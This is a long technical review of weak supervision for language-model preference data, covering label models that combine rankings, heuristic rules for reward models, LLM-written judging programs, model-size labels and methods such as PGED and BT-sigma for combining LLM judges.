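All of these figures describe the end model, so it is hard to judge the combined rankings from them. A film's cast and genre don't determine its rating, so the end model put 23% of pairs in the wrong order even with perfect training labels. That limit can hide differences in label quality, and training also averages out some random label errors. The scores for IMDb and the true rankings are nearly identical, but the two sites may still rank films differently.

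Weighting mattered more when the team used the same three rating sites to predict ratings instead of rankings. A plain average of the three gave a mean squared error of 0.2754, worse than the 0.2690 from MovieLens alone. The label model reduced the error to 0.2451, close to the 0.2399 from training on half of the true ratings. Weighting may have mattered more here because some sites give more generous scores than others, which distorts an average of ratings but doesn't change each site's ranking.

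### Simulated sources, and whether five are enough

To test larger panels, Shin and colleagues simulated sources by drawing each one's rankings from a Mallows model, which adds noise to the correct ranking. A third of the sources had a $\theta$ between 0.2 and 1, which for five items means ordering between 58% and 83% of pairs correctly. The other two-thirds had a $\theta$ of at most 0.01 and were barely better than chance, ordering no more than 50.4% of pairs correctly.

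With 12 of these sources, of which about four were useful, the end model beat one trained on 20% of the true rankings. The end model kept improving as the team added sources, up to 18.

The comparison method, an adaptation of Snorkel that treated every possible order as an unrelated class, couldn't reach the same performance even with 18 sources. Five films have 120 possible orders, and even the best simulated source would get the whole order right only about 20% of the time, though it gets 83% of pairs right. A label model that gives no credit for near misses discards most of the information in such a source's rankings, so this result is good evidence for using a distance between rankings.

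The paper's introduction gives five as the number of sources needed to beat a model trained on a smaller number of true labels, but the results section gives 12. The chart of simulated results in the version that Shin and colleagues published at ICLR has marks at 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 sources, but none at five. The introduction may refer to an experiment in the appendix that used exactly five sources, on board games. If so, the claim is weak, because the advantage there was 0.0006 and the supervised result varied by 0.0094 between runs. Twelve is the figure to use for the simulated sources. Neither number is a good guide to other sources, since three good rating sites were enough for films.

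The simulated sources also make independent errors of exactly the type that the label model expects, so combining enough of them is bound to produce the right ranking. A real application would have to establish that its sources behave this way. A further simulation, on lists of 10 and 20 items, measured the combined rankings directly, without an end model. The estimated weights performed nearly as well as the true ones, and their advantage over equal votes was largest when there were few sources. However, the sources differed greatly in quality. On ten items, the good ones ordered at least 97% of pairs correctly and the poor ones about 60%.

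### Board games and search results

The board-game experiment with real sources is closer to what a developer would face without other ratings. The correct order came from BoardGameGeek, a website for board-game players that ranks games with its own formula. The five sources ranked games by how many users owned them, wanted them, wished for them or offered them for trade, and by the number of comments.

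After training on 5,000 sets ranked by these five rules, the end model scored 0.1915, where lower is better. It scored 0.1921 with 250 correctly ranked sets and 0.1829 with 500, so the rules were worth about 250 true rankings. That is useful where true rankings are expensive, but it is far from matching the full set. The end model's inputs included the five counts that the rules used, so it could have done well simply by learning to imitate the rules. A reward model could do the same when its labels come from a length rule, since the length of a response can be worked out from its text.

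Simple rules did much worse at predicting the games' average ratings. The end model had a mean squared error of 0.8824 when it learned from rules applied to 14,422 games, but only 0.4605 when it learned from the true ratings of 144 games. The paper describes the rules' performance as comparable to supervised training, but that supervised model learned from games the team deliberately chose as a "bad" training set. The number of owners may put games in roughly the right order but be a poor guide to how far apart their ratings are.

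The appendix also reports a test on web search using MSLR-WEB10K, a Microsoft dataset that grades pages by their relevance to a query. Ranking web pages resembles ranking responses more than ranking films does. The items are texts that answer a query, and the sources are simple measures of how well each text matches it, along with a count of clicks. Combining the sources gave a distance of 0.3929, while BM25, a standard word-matching formula, gave 0.4001 on its own. Training on 10% of the true labels gave 0.4003, and training on 25% gave 0.3736.

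The improvement over BM25 is about as large as the variation between runs (0.005 to 0.006). The end model still put 39% of pairs in the wrong order, even though the team had made the task easier by choosing five pages with five different grades for each query. On another measure, which rewards putting the most relevant page first, the combined sources (0.7402) beat the model trained on 25% of the labels. But the table lists the same score and spread for that model and BM25 (0.7288 ± 0.0077), which looks like a copying error.

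### From films to responses

Shin wrote for Snorkel AI that more sources had brought accuracy "comparable to human annotations". Those annotations were TMDb users' ratings and BoardGameGeek's rankings; nobody ranked sets of five films for the experiment. The experiment compared end models trained on different labels, so it doesn't show that the combined rankings agreed with people's own rankings. The claim about adding sources best fits the simulated runs, where each new source was another noisy copy of the correct answer. With real sources, it holds for the three film-rating sites but not for the board-game rules.

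The film-rating sites were unusually good sources because they measured almost the same thing as the target. IMDb and TMDb scores both average many viewers' opinions of a film. The equivalent for language-model responses would be ratings of the same responses by several other groups of people, which developers want to avoid paying for.

Existing reward models and capable language-model judges are the most plausible substitutes. A reward model trained on many people's earlier comparisons applies some of their preferences to responses nobody has rated. But it has to predict what people would think of a new response, whereas IMDb had already recorded what viewers thought of the film. Rules based on features of the text, such as length, are more like revenue and vote counts. A panel consisting mostly of such rules would resemble the board-game experiment, or the film experiment without the good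 half of its rankings.

The target film ranking also differs from preference data because it averages ratings from many TMDb users, which removes much of the individual taste and carelessness. Preference data usually records one annotator's ranking of each set of responses. Annotators often disagree, so even a combined ranking that matched average opinion perfectly would often differ from that one person's ranking.

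Near-ties are probably also more common among responses. Five films drawn at random can range from a classic to a flop, while several responses from one model to the same prompt may be nearly equal in quality. That would make good and bad sources harder to tell apart.

Responses have one advantage over films: every prompt brings new texts, and a developer can generate as many as the budget allows. The 5,000 training sets had 25,000 places to fill from fewer than 5,000 films, so each film appeared more than five times on average. If IMDb users overrated a film, the same error recurred in every set that included it. The sets therefore held fewer independent observations of each source's reliability than 5,000 sets without repeated films would have.

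None of these differences rules out applying the method to model responses, but only a test on responses can show how much they matter. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have applied the ranking version of the method to sets of three or more model responses. The later ranking experiments by Vishwakarma and colleagues used simulated lists of four items. The closest test of the group's own method is in *CARE*, which applied the numerical-score version to language-model judges, including on pairwise preferences.

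Other researchers have used different statistical models for the same goal. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) estimates judges' reliability from their numerical ratings, without human labels. *Who can we trust?* (2026) also works without human labels, but uses judges' comparisons of two responses at a time. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) weights judges without using correct answers too, but it uses 18 judges to rank 45 language models by overall quality, instead of ranking the responses to each prompt.

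## Can simple rules stand in for annotators when a reward model is trained?

Researchers have tested simple rules on preference data mostly with pairs of responses, the shortest possible rankings. Two rankings of a pair either agree or are opposites, so Snorkel's original label model with two categories is enough to combine them. The fullest test is *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, from October 2024. Ben Hauptvogel and three colleagues wrote rules for choosing between two responses, combined the rules' votes with Snorkel, and trained reward models on the resulting labels. They did not use the reward models to train a language model with reinforcement learning.

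### Text features and word lists

The team used four datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful and less harmful reply in each of about 169,000 pairs. In MT-Bench, annotators, mostly graduate students, compared about 3,300 pairs of responses from six models. The other two datasets are versions of UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated four responses to each prompt. In one version, the preferred response is chosen by GPT-4's overall score. In the other, GPT-4's ratings on separate criteria, such as truthfulness, are averaged, and the top response is paired with a random one of the other three.

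Each rule compares the two responses on one feature and abstains when they tie or fall outside a range that the team set. Separate rules favor the response that is longer, is harder to read on the Flesch scale, has a less varied vocabulary, is more positive in tone, or contains more numbers. Another rule counts phrases that match patterns proposed by GPT-4, such as expressions of uncertainty. The team kept only the patterns that appeared at least 10% more often in either the preferred or the rejected responses. On HH-RLHF, three more rules count words from lists of offensive, harmful and obscene terms. On the averaged UltraFeedback data, such words were more common in the preferred responses, so the team omitted the lists there rather than favor responses that used more of these words.

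These rules take little compute to run, but the team studied labeled pairs, 10% of each large dataset, to set their direction and cutoffs. The table gives each rule's accuracy on those same pairs, counting only the ones where the rule votes.

| Source | HH-RLHF | MT-Bench | UltraFeedback, overall score | UltraFeedback, averaged ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 52.4% | 70.0% | 57.0% | 67.4% |
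| Reading ease | 52.7% | 60.5% | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Vocabulary | 53.7% | 61.7% | 53.9% | 63.9% |
| Tone | 52.4% | 59.4% | 55.1% | 55.9% |
| Numbers | 53.3% | 63.5% | 61.4% | 71.7% |
| Phrases | 54.4% | 58.5% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Word lists | 57.3–60.0% | – | – | – |
| Label model, same pairs | 53.2% | 67.8% | 57.4% | 66.0% |
| Label model, remaining pairs | 53.0% | – | 56.6% | 64.5% |

The most accurate rule on HH-RLHF, the list of offensive words, was right on exactly 60% of the pairs it ranked, but it ranked only 1.3% of all pairs. Better weighting could not have made the rules reliable, because even if all nine had made independent errors, the best possible combination would have been right about 55% of the time.

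Given how accurate the six rules are individually, combining them would have reached about 71% on the averaged UltraFeedback ratings if their errors were independent. The combination reached 66%, which is no better than using the length rule alone and tossing a coin when it abstains. On MT-Bench, the length rule with a coin toss would have done slightly better than the combination (69% against 67.8%). The likely reason is that several of the rules indirectly measure length. A longer response has room for more numbers. It also repeats more words, which lowers the vocabulary score (distinct words divided by total words) even when the vocabulary is just as rich.

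### What the reward models learned

For each large dataset, Hauptvogel's team kept the original labels on 1% to 10% of the pairs and replaced the rest with the label model's output. They trained one reward model on the original labels alone and others on the original labels plus varying numbers of weak labels. Each reward model was a DeBERTa V3, a network that processes text but doesn't generate it. The team measured performance with the F1 score, which balances two kinds of error. On these pairs it can be read much like accuracy, and guessing scores about 50.

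| Dataset and share of original labels | Original labels only | Best run with weak labels (number added) | All weak labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, 10% | 59.50 | 57.65 (956) | 52.09 |
| HH-RLHF, 5% | 56.14 | 56.01 (988) | 51.61 |
| HH-RLHF, 2% | 53.78 | 54.69 (2,432) | 52.15 |
| HH-RLHF, 1% | 53.14 | 54.06 (1,051) | 51.74 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score, 10% | 64.30 | 64.73 (476) | 58.30 |
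| UltraFeedback, overall score, 5% | 61.34 | 63.42 (1,890) | 58.63 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score, 2% | 58.12 | 60.77 (2,106) | 58.81 |
| UltraFeedback, averaged ratings, 10% | 71.60 | 73.51 (692) | 65.61 |
| UltraFeedback, averaged ratings, 5% | 69.00 | 70.99 (323) | 65.28 |
| UltraFeedback, averaged ratings, 2% | 65.11 | 68.28 (453) | 64.54 |
| MT-Bench, all training pairs | 71.23 | 78.24 (16,522) | 75.97 |

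Weak labels gave no gain on HH-RLHF when the reward model already had 5% or 10% of the human labels, and less than a point when it had fewer. On UltraFeedback the gains were mostly two or three points. These gains are somewhat inflated because the middle column shows the best of 4 to 14 runs, chosen by test score. If they are taken at face value, adding weak labels to 5% of the original UltraFeedback labels helped slightly less than doubling the original labels to 10%, though this would save GPT-4 labels rather than human ones.

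As the last column shows, when the team added every weak label, the reward model's score on the three large datasets dropped to roughly the accuracy of the label model itself, as if the network had learned to imitate the rules. In the 5% run on UltraFeedback's overall scores, the team added 45,954 labels that were right 57% of the time. If the errors had been random, these labels would have helped modestly, carrying about as much information as 800 correct ones. But a rule's errors depend on the text. The length rule makes the same mistake whenever a padded response is compared with a short, accurate one, so the network is trained on thousands of consistent examples of that mistake. In this run, the weak labels also outnumbered the originals by 19 to 1.

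Weak labels therefore help most when the reward model isn't yet better than the rules. A reward model trained on 2% of the overall-score labels scored 58, while the rules were right on 57% of pairs, and adding weak labels improved the model at every quantity tested. With 10% of HH-RLHF, the model scored 59.5 and the rules were right on only 53% of pairs, and every quantity of weak labels made the model worse.

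The team's remedy was to keep only the pairs for which the label model's probability was far from 50%, with confidence cutoffs as high as 0.9997. On the large datasets, all the best runs used small, strictly filtered sets, so the confidence values were useful for sorting pairs, but they were far too high as probabilities. In the 5% run on HH-RLHF, about half of the weak labels had a confidence of at least 0.90. If those values had been accurate, at least 70% of all the labels would have been correct, but only 53% were. Overlapping rules would produce this kind of overconfidence, because a response's length then counts as several reasons to prefer it.

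MT-Bench looks like the exception, because its best run used a large weak set. The team had too few pairs to split, so it trained on 898 labeled pairs and used two small models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, to generate about 24,000 new ones for the rules to label. Adding 16,522 of these raised the score from 71.23 to 78.24. But the test set had only 386 pairs, which gives each score a standard error of about 2 points, and the score fell from 77.25 with 1,902 new pairs to 72.02 with 2,416. All 13 runs with weak labels beat the run without them, by 3 points on average. That is encouraging, but all 13 comparisons share one baseline run and one small test set, so a baseline that scored low by chance would produce the same pattern.

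The paper attributes its weaker results on HH-RLHF to simple heuristics failing to capture the complexity of human judgment. MT-Bench doesn't fit that explanation, since people labeled it too and the length rule did best there. The choice of responses may matter as much as who judges them. MT-Bench pairs GPT-4's responses with those of much less capable models, and a difference that large is probably visible in crude features more often than one between two similar replies.

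As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a larger test set. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) has the most similar design, but it uses a small language model instead of rules. The model is fine-tuned on some of HH-RLHF's human labels (34,000 pairs in the paper's example) and then labels the remaining pairs.

### Mistakes that better weights cannot fix

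Hauptvogel's team also looked at pairs that the label model got wrong. In one, the prompt asks for the year Nebraska joined the union, and the label model ranked the response "What year?" above the correct answer, "1867".

That response is longer, and none of the rules checks facts. Only the rule that counts numbers seems likely to favor "1867", and it votes on just 7% of HH-RLHF pairs. Estimating reliability more accurately would not help with such a pair, because no source on the panel has information about when Nebraska became a state. The team suggests adding a source that looks facts up in a database or asks a language model, but concedes that this would be expensive and no longer a simple heuristic.

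Another pair concerns how to access the dark web. The label model ranked a long answer full of pointers to guides and forums above two sentences recommending Tor, but the annotator preferred the two sentences. Most of the features favored the long answer because it was longer, harder to read, more repetitive, and contained some of the approved phrases. This gave the label model high confidence in its ranking, so filtering by confidence would tend to keep the error in the training data.

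An alternative to weighing votes is to put the criteria in a strict order. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design*, Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023) compare two responses on the most important criterion first. If the gap is larger than a set margin, they prefer the response that does better on that criterion. Otherwise, they move to the next one, and they discard the pair if no criterion separates the two. When correctness ranks above length, a correct response therefore beats a longer incorrect one, however many rules reward length.

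In their language-model test, Bukharin and colleagues ordered the criteria as correctness, helpfulness, coherence, complexity, and verbosity. A small model trained with DPO on the resulting pairs beat its starting version 65% of the time, as judged by three reward models and Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 57% for the better of two models trained on weighted sums of the same ratings. The weighted-sum models were trained with a different algorithm, so the ordering may not explain the whole difference. The larger obstacle is that the method needs existing correctness scores. They took theirs from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators had already rated every response on all five criteria.

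Explicit rules can choose between two responses using a language model's answers to questions about them. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B answer fixed questions about each prompt and response, such as whether the prompt asks for step-by-step instructions and whether the response is a refusal. Eight handwritten rules turn the answers into one of five verdicts, ranked from helpful compliance down to harmful compliance. The response with the higher verdict is labeled as preferred.

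On 443 pairs, the rule-based labels matched the same model's direct verdicts 79% of the time. After DPO training on the rule-based labels, Gemma 4 12B refused 40.5% of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, compared with 45.6% after training on the direct verdicts and 45.2% before training. It refused toxic prompts at nearly the same rate with either set of labels. The comparison is limited because the pairs had been selected using the rules.

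The main attraction of simple rules is that anyone can trace a label back to the answers behind it, but those answers can be wrong. On a set of prompts that six people had annotated, Llama's answer to whether a prompt asked for explicit steps matched theirs only 76% of the time. In all 43 errors, Llama answered yes when the annotators had answered no. Under the rules, a sensitive request for steps should be refused, so this error can get a useful response labeled "harmful compliance".

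### Programs written by a language model

A language model can write the rules instead of a person. In *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025) had GPT-4o write 52 short Python programs that each score a response. The programs cover structure, relevance to the prompt, readability, bias, factual accuracy and safety, and some call small trained models, for example to detect hate speech. Together they capture more than word counts do. Two of the three researchers also worked on Shin's ranking method or its follow-up, but for pairs this paper too used Snorkel.

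Weighting mattered more here than for the handwritten rules. On the Prometheus dataset, the accuracy of the combined labels rose from about 59% with three programs to 82.2% with all 52, 5.2 points better than a majority vote. Accuracy was still rising at 52 programs, so more might have helped. But the reference labels in Prometheus come from GPT-4, so the 82.2% measures agreement with a language model rather than with people.

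The team then trained reward models on the program labels and compared them with reward models trained on the datasets' own labels, which came from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The programs cost about five cents in total to write, while the team estimated that having GPT-4o label each dataset would cost between \$133 and \$300. The program labels produced clearly worse reward models in most tests. On held-out pairs from JudgeLM, another dataset, the model trained on program labels scored 72.8%, compared with 82.9% for the model trained on the dataset's own labels. On the ordinary chat questions in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the models trained on program labels scored between 67% and 83%, compared with 92% to 95% for the others.

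The program-trained models did score higher on RewardBench's hard chat questions for two of the three datasets, by 2.2 and 8.7 points. Where the gap was 2.2 points, both models did worse than guessing, at 40.6% and 38.4%.

A successor, *Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026), narrowed the gap. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 programs from ten sets of criteria, and each program could abstain when its scores for the two responses were close. The team used 500 labeled pairs per dataset to set the abstention margins and choose the best programs, fewer than twenty in each case. Across five datasets, the combined verdict was right on 78.1% of pairs. That matched OLMo 2 13B, an open language model used as a judge, at 47 times the speed, and was about 8 points below GPT-5. It was also much better than the result from handwritten features, though on different data. But 500 labeled pairs are enough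 to measure each program's accuracy to within about 2 points, so the method no longer depends on inferring reliability from agreement among the programs.

Reward models trained on 20,000 of these program labels again scored lower than ones trained on GPT-4's labels when tested on the same dataset (92.2% against 97.2% on Prometheus, 82.8% against 90.2% on JudgeLM). On RewardBench they scored higher, averaging 55.8% against 52.2% for Prometheus and 61.6% against 57.5% for JudgeLM. The paper presents this as a success for the programs, but the reward models on both sides are weak, and one is barely above chance. The GPT-4 baseline also varies widely between studies. On the ordinary chat questions, the 2025 team's reward model trained on Prometheus's GPT-4 labels scored 91.9%, while the 2026 team's, which used a different starting model and a third as many pairs, scored 68.4%.

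Programs cost less than GPT-4, but the savings are small in absolute terms. The 2026 team puts GPT-4's labels for 20,000 Prometheus pairs at \$364 and its own programs at \$7. At GPT-4's rate, the 2,400 or so labels that rules roughly replaced in the 5% run on UltraFeedback would have cost about \$44. Programs make more sense when speed matters or when there are millions of pairs. They can also act as a first pass, with only low-confidence pairs sent on to a small language model. When the team tried this, accuracy usually peaked with 32% to 42% of pairs sent on, and was higher than when the language model labeled every pair.

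Because programs are readable, people can also repair them. The team changed one response in a well-matched pair, for example by adding formatting, and counted how often the verdict flipped. Extra formatting flipped 23% of the programs' verdicts. After a coding agent removed the bonuses for lists and headings, the rate fell to 14%. But the formatted response won slightly more often after the edit (53%, up from 49%), so the repair made the verdicts more stable without removing the preference for formatting.

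General-purpose programs still can't check whether Nebraska joined the Union in 1867, but a program written for one particular prompt could contain the answer. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), a language model writes programs for each search topic, which can then label any number of documents. The programs' agreement with human assessors matched that of Claude Sonnet 5.5 judging the documents directly, and they cost less than 50 cents per topic. However, judging whether a document is relevant is easier than judging which of two relevant answers is better. Writing the programs is also only worth the cost when each topic has many texts to judge, and a preference dataset may have only two or four responses per prompt.

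### Guessing quality from who wrote the response

The simplest rule ranks responses by which model produced them, regardless of the text. In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) assumed that larger models with more and better example conversations in their prompts write better responses. They set up five versions of Meta's LLaMA, from a 30-billion-parameter model with three carefully written examples down to a 7-billion-parameter model with one ordinary example, and ranked the five responses to each prompt in that order.

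A reward model trained on about 13,700 of the resulting pairs agreed with annotators on 65.2% of the pairs in a part of HH-RLHF that concerns helpfulness. Training on all 43,835 human-labeled pairs gave 71.8%, and always picking the longer response gave 59.4%. (On HH-RLHF as a whole, Hauptvogel's length rule managed only 52%. The full dataset also contains judgments about harm, where a longer answer may well be worse.)

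Comparisons based on the assumption needed substantial filtering. Kim and colleagues discarded responses with phrases such as "I don't know" and pairs whose preferred response was suspiciously short. Without this filter, accuracy fell to 55.5%. They also dropped pairs whose assumed order contradicted the scores of a second reward model, which they had trained on a question-and-answer website. When GPT-4 compared the five versions with a common rival, the results broadly supported the assumed order, but further comparisons showed that good examples could matter more than model size. A 7-billion-parameter model with the careful examples, which was not one of the five, won 52 of 160 contests, while the 30-billion-parameter model with ordinary examples won 39.

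At least one major open project has since adopted a simpler form of the idea as standard practice. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) took responses from the 3-billion- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 models and always labeled the larger model's response as preferred. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of these labels. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on them with DPO averaged 63.4 on 11 benchmarks, up from 57.2. With GPT-4o's labels on the same pairs it averaged 62.9, so the more expensive labels did not improve the average. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open family of models, describes tuning its reasoning model on answers from Qwen3 32B paired with deliberately worse ones.

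These tests skip the reward model, and most of the benchmarks measure skills such as mathematics and coding instead of what people prefer. The labels also have a flaw that more data can't cure. If the larger model uses some stylistic feature in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller one in a share $p_r$, a classifier that looks only at this feature recovers the labels with accuracy

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

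as Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show. If the larger model uses bullet points 90% of the time and the smaller one 30%, then "prefer bullet points" fits 80% of the labels. A model in training can learn that shortcut without learning anything about quality.

The shortcuts exist in practice. In pairs of responses from two Qwen3 models, the preferred response was longer 82% of the time, compared with 55% in a dataset where a language model had judged responses from many models. Two OLMo 2 models wrote responses of similar length, but formatting marks still distinguished their answers to mathematics problems. When Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on the judged dataset, its benchmark average rose by 4.8 points. When they used the same prompts but took the responses from single pairs of models, the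 average fell by 0.1 points.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Geng's team compared two ways of labeling the same pairs and found little difference. But if those pairs came from only two models, GPT-4o's labels would carry much of the same stylistic signal, because they mostly favor the same model. Curci's team changed the responses along with the labels, so its result is stronger evidence against drawing all the responses from two models than against the size rule.

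Drawing responses from nine models weakened the shortcuts and improved the average for three of the four models the team trained, though the average remained well below that of the judged data. Ranking responses by model size also stopped working, because size is a poor guide to quality across model families (Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters outperforms Qwen 1.5 with 4 billion). The team had to rank the nine models by their benchmark scores instead.

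## How are the rankings of several language-model judges combined?

Unlike a length rule, a language-model judge can recognize that "What year?" doesn't answer a question about Nebraska. But judges also make mistakes and sometimes contradict themselves. When a judge compares responses two at a time, it may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such a loop is useless for training a reward model because no scores can satisfy all three preferences. The closest fit under the Bradley-Terry formula gives the three responses equal scores.

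### How often judges contradict themselves

In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B write ten responses to each problem and asked several judges to compare every pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, at least one loop appeared in 64% of the sets of comparisons for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems, and in 38% of those for MATH, a set of competition problems.

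Even a fairly accurate judge can produce loops this often. Ten responses make 45 pairs. If the judge gets only one pair wrong, the result is still a ranking when the two responses are neighbors in the true order, but an error on any of the other 36 pairs creates a loop. An error rate of about 3% on those 36 pairs would be enough to put a loop in 64% of the sets. Loops also arise among equally good responses, such as programs that all pass the tests, but these loops do little harm because any order of those responses is acceptable.

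A judge can also avoid loops and still be wrong, as a rule that ranks responses by length does when its rankings are bad. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer loops with GPT-4o than with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that better judges are more consistent. But reasoning step by step before choosing between two responses made judges more accurate and also led to more loops. Changing the prompt doesn't seem to eliminate loops either. *ELSPR* (2025) describes an earlier attempt with six prompt templates that brought only limited improvement.

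### Adding up the votes and breaking the loops

Hu and colleagues' method, PGED (preference graph ensemble and denoising), pools several judges' comparisons and then removes the contradictions. The published version is *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2026). One of the authors, Alexander Ratner, led the work on Snorkel.

Each judge compares every pair of responses in both orders. Every win becomes an arrow from the winner to the loser, and PGED adds up the arrows from all the judges. It then looks for the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose removal leaves no loops, and removes them. It ranks each response by how many others one can reach from it by following the remaining arrows.

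Suppose that seven judges rank three responses. Three judges return A-B-C, two return B-C-A, and two return C-A-B.

| Pair | Votes | Arrow left after opposing votes cancel |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 to 2 for A | A → B, weight 3 |
| B and C | 5 to 2 for B | B → C, weight 3 |
| A and C | 4 to 3 for C | C → A, weight 1 |

The three arrows form a loop. The cheapest way to break it is to remove the arrow from C to A, which leaves A-B-C.

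The Kemeny rule gives the same answer. A-B-C contradicts 2 votes on the first pair, 2 on the second and 4 on the third, so its total Kendall tau distance to the seven rankings is 8. The next-best orders, B-C-A and C-A-B, each have a total of 10. The methods agree because the weight of the removed arrows is the number of votes that the final ranking contradicts. PGED's second step is therefore the Kemeny rule with equal votes, extended to judges whose own choices may form loops.

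In practice, PGED uses a shortcut that doesn't always find the lightest set. It moves any response that beats no others to the bottom and any response that loses to no others to the top. When there are no such responses, it gives the next-highest place to the response with the largest surplus of wins over losses, sets that response aside, and repeats. The shortcut is hardly necessary for ten responses, since an exact search would take only about 5,100 steps.

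The team also proves that PGED recovers the true order with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of judges grows, provided that the judges err independently and each gets any given pair right more than half the time. With few judges, this result guarantees nothing. The main experiments used three or four judges, but if ten responses have a strict true order and every judge is right on 90% of pairs, the lower bound on the probability stays below zero until there are 57 judges.

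### Choosing the best of ten responses

In the largest test, Qwen2 72B wrote ten responses to each question in five benchmarks, and each method chose one. PGED combined three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. The table gives its average score over the five benchmarks and its scores on HumanEval and on AlpacaEval, the benchmark closest to preference data.

| How the response was chosen | Average | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
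|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 51.29 | 57.93 | 29.58 |
| Qwen2 72B as the only judge | 53.07 | 60.97 | 31.04 |
| Qwen2 72B, loops removed | 55.02 | 68.90 | 31.17 |
| Three small judges, majority vote | 53.73 | 66.18 | 29.57 |
| Three small judges, arrows added up, loops kept | 54.87 | 69.25 | 30.98 |
| Three small judges, PGED | 56.98 | 71.86 | 32.95 |

PGED beat the single large judge by 3.9 points, but about half of that lead disappears when the large judge's loops are removed too. More than half of the 3.9 points also comes from HumanEval, which has 164 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The paper's appendix lists an average of 56.05 for the same three judges, which would put PGED only one point ahead of the large judge with its loops removed.

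On AlpacaEval, a majority vote of the small judges did no better than random choice. PGED scored 3.4 points higher than random choice, which is encouraging, but the benchmark's scores come from a language model.

The method takes 270 judgments per prompt, because three judges each compare every pair of ten responses in both orders. When Hu and colleagues chose the most informative pairs first, half of the comparisons gave an average of 54.91, against 56.05 for the full set. They also report that their small judges cost 39% as much as the large judge (\$0.09 against \$0.23 per million input tokens). Unless that price already covers all three small judges, using them costs slightly more than using the large one.

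### Training on the chosen responses

The team also used PGED to select training data. They took 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, had Qwen1.5 14B write eight responses to each, and kept only the response that PGED ranked first. They then trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B to imitate the chosen responses, and used an existing reward model to score the trained models' responses to prompts from HH-RLHF.

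| Training responses | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 64.89 | 62.55 |
| Random choice | 66.56 | 61.11 |
| Longest response | 66.58 | 62.31 |
| Qwen2 72B as judge, with a different method of resolving contradictions | 66.40 | 62.05 |
| PGED with three small judges | 68.72 | 66.61 |

Mistral improved only when trained on PGED's choices, and the 4-point gain is large compared with the differences among the other methods. This is some of the most direct evidence that combining judges can produce better training data. But the experiment used neither RLHF nor DPO, and it used only the top response in the combined ranking. No person judged the outputs, and the experiment included no comparison with responses that people had chosen. The team also didn't train on responses chosen by a majority vote, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of removing loops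 from that of having three judges.

### Giving judges different weights

PGED gives every judge an equal vote. Hu and colleagues also tried weighting judges by their measured accuracy, but this raised the average only from 56.05 to 56.23. In their worked example the weights were 0.33, 0.35 and 0.32, so any two judges who agreed would outvote the third, as they would with equal weights. Weights matter more when the panel is larger or its members differ more. Developers who have no correct answers to measure accuracy against have to infer the weights from the judgments.

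BT-sigma, the method in *Who can we trust?*, does this by adding one number per judge to the Bradley-Terry formula. If responses $i$ and $j$ have quality scores $s_i$ and $s_j$, the probability that judge $k$ prefers $i$ is

$$P_k(i \succ j) = \sigma\left(\frac{s_i - s_j}{b_k}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $b_k$ is the judge's own parameter (the "sigma" of the name). When the scores differ by 1, a judge with $b = 0.5$ prefers the better response with a probability of 88%. For a judge with $b = 4$ it is 56%, which is close to guessing.

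The method takes the probability each judge assigns to its choice, averages it over the two orders, and finds the scores and values of $b$ that best reproduce all these probabilities. Scores can't reproduce a loop, so a judge with many loops ends up with a high $b$ and little influence. For a single judge, $b$ has no meaning, because doubling both $b$ and all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged.

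The experiments used eight open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. On SummEval, which has 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles, BT-sigma's rankings had an average correlation of 0.505 with human ratings. The Bradley-Terry model with equal weights reached 0.494, and averaging the judges' probabilities gave 0.452. On Topical-Chat, with six replies to each of 60 conversations, the corresponding figures were 0.598, 0.585 and 0.546. BT-sigma also did better on both datasets than a method that used human ratings to correct each judge's overconfidence or underconfidence.

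However, the best single judge on SummEval, Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.504, so combining eight judges gained almost nothing over using it alone. A developer without human ratings wouldn't know which judge was best, though the fitted parameters would help identify it. Across the eight judges, the correlation between $1/b_k$ and accuracy on SummEval was 0.72.

The correlation between $1/b_k$ and freedom from loops was higher still, at 0.90, so BT-sigma measures consistency more directly than accuracy, and a judge that consistently prefers long answers could look reliable. The loop measure probably also includes cases in which a judge changed its choice when the responses swapped places. For one quality on Topical-Chat, the paper reports an average loop rate of 0.44. With six responses and one winner per pair, at most 8 of the 20 possible triples can form loops, a rate of 0.40.

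### Learning from ratings instead of comparisons

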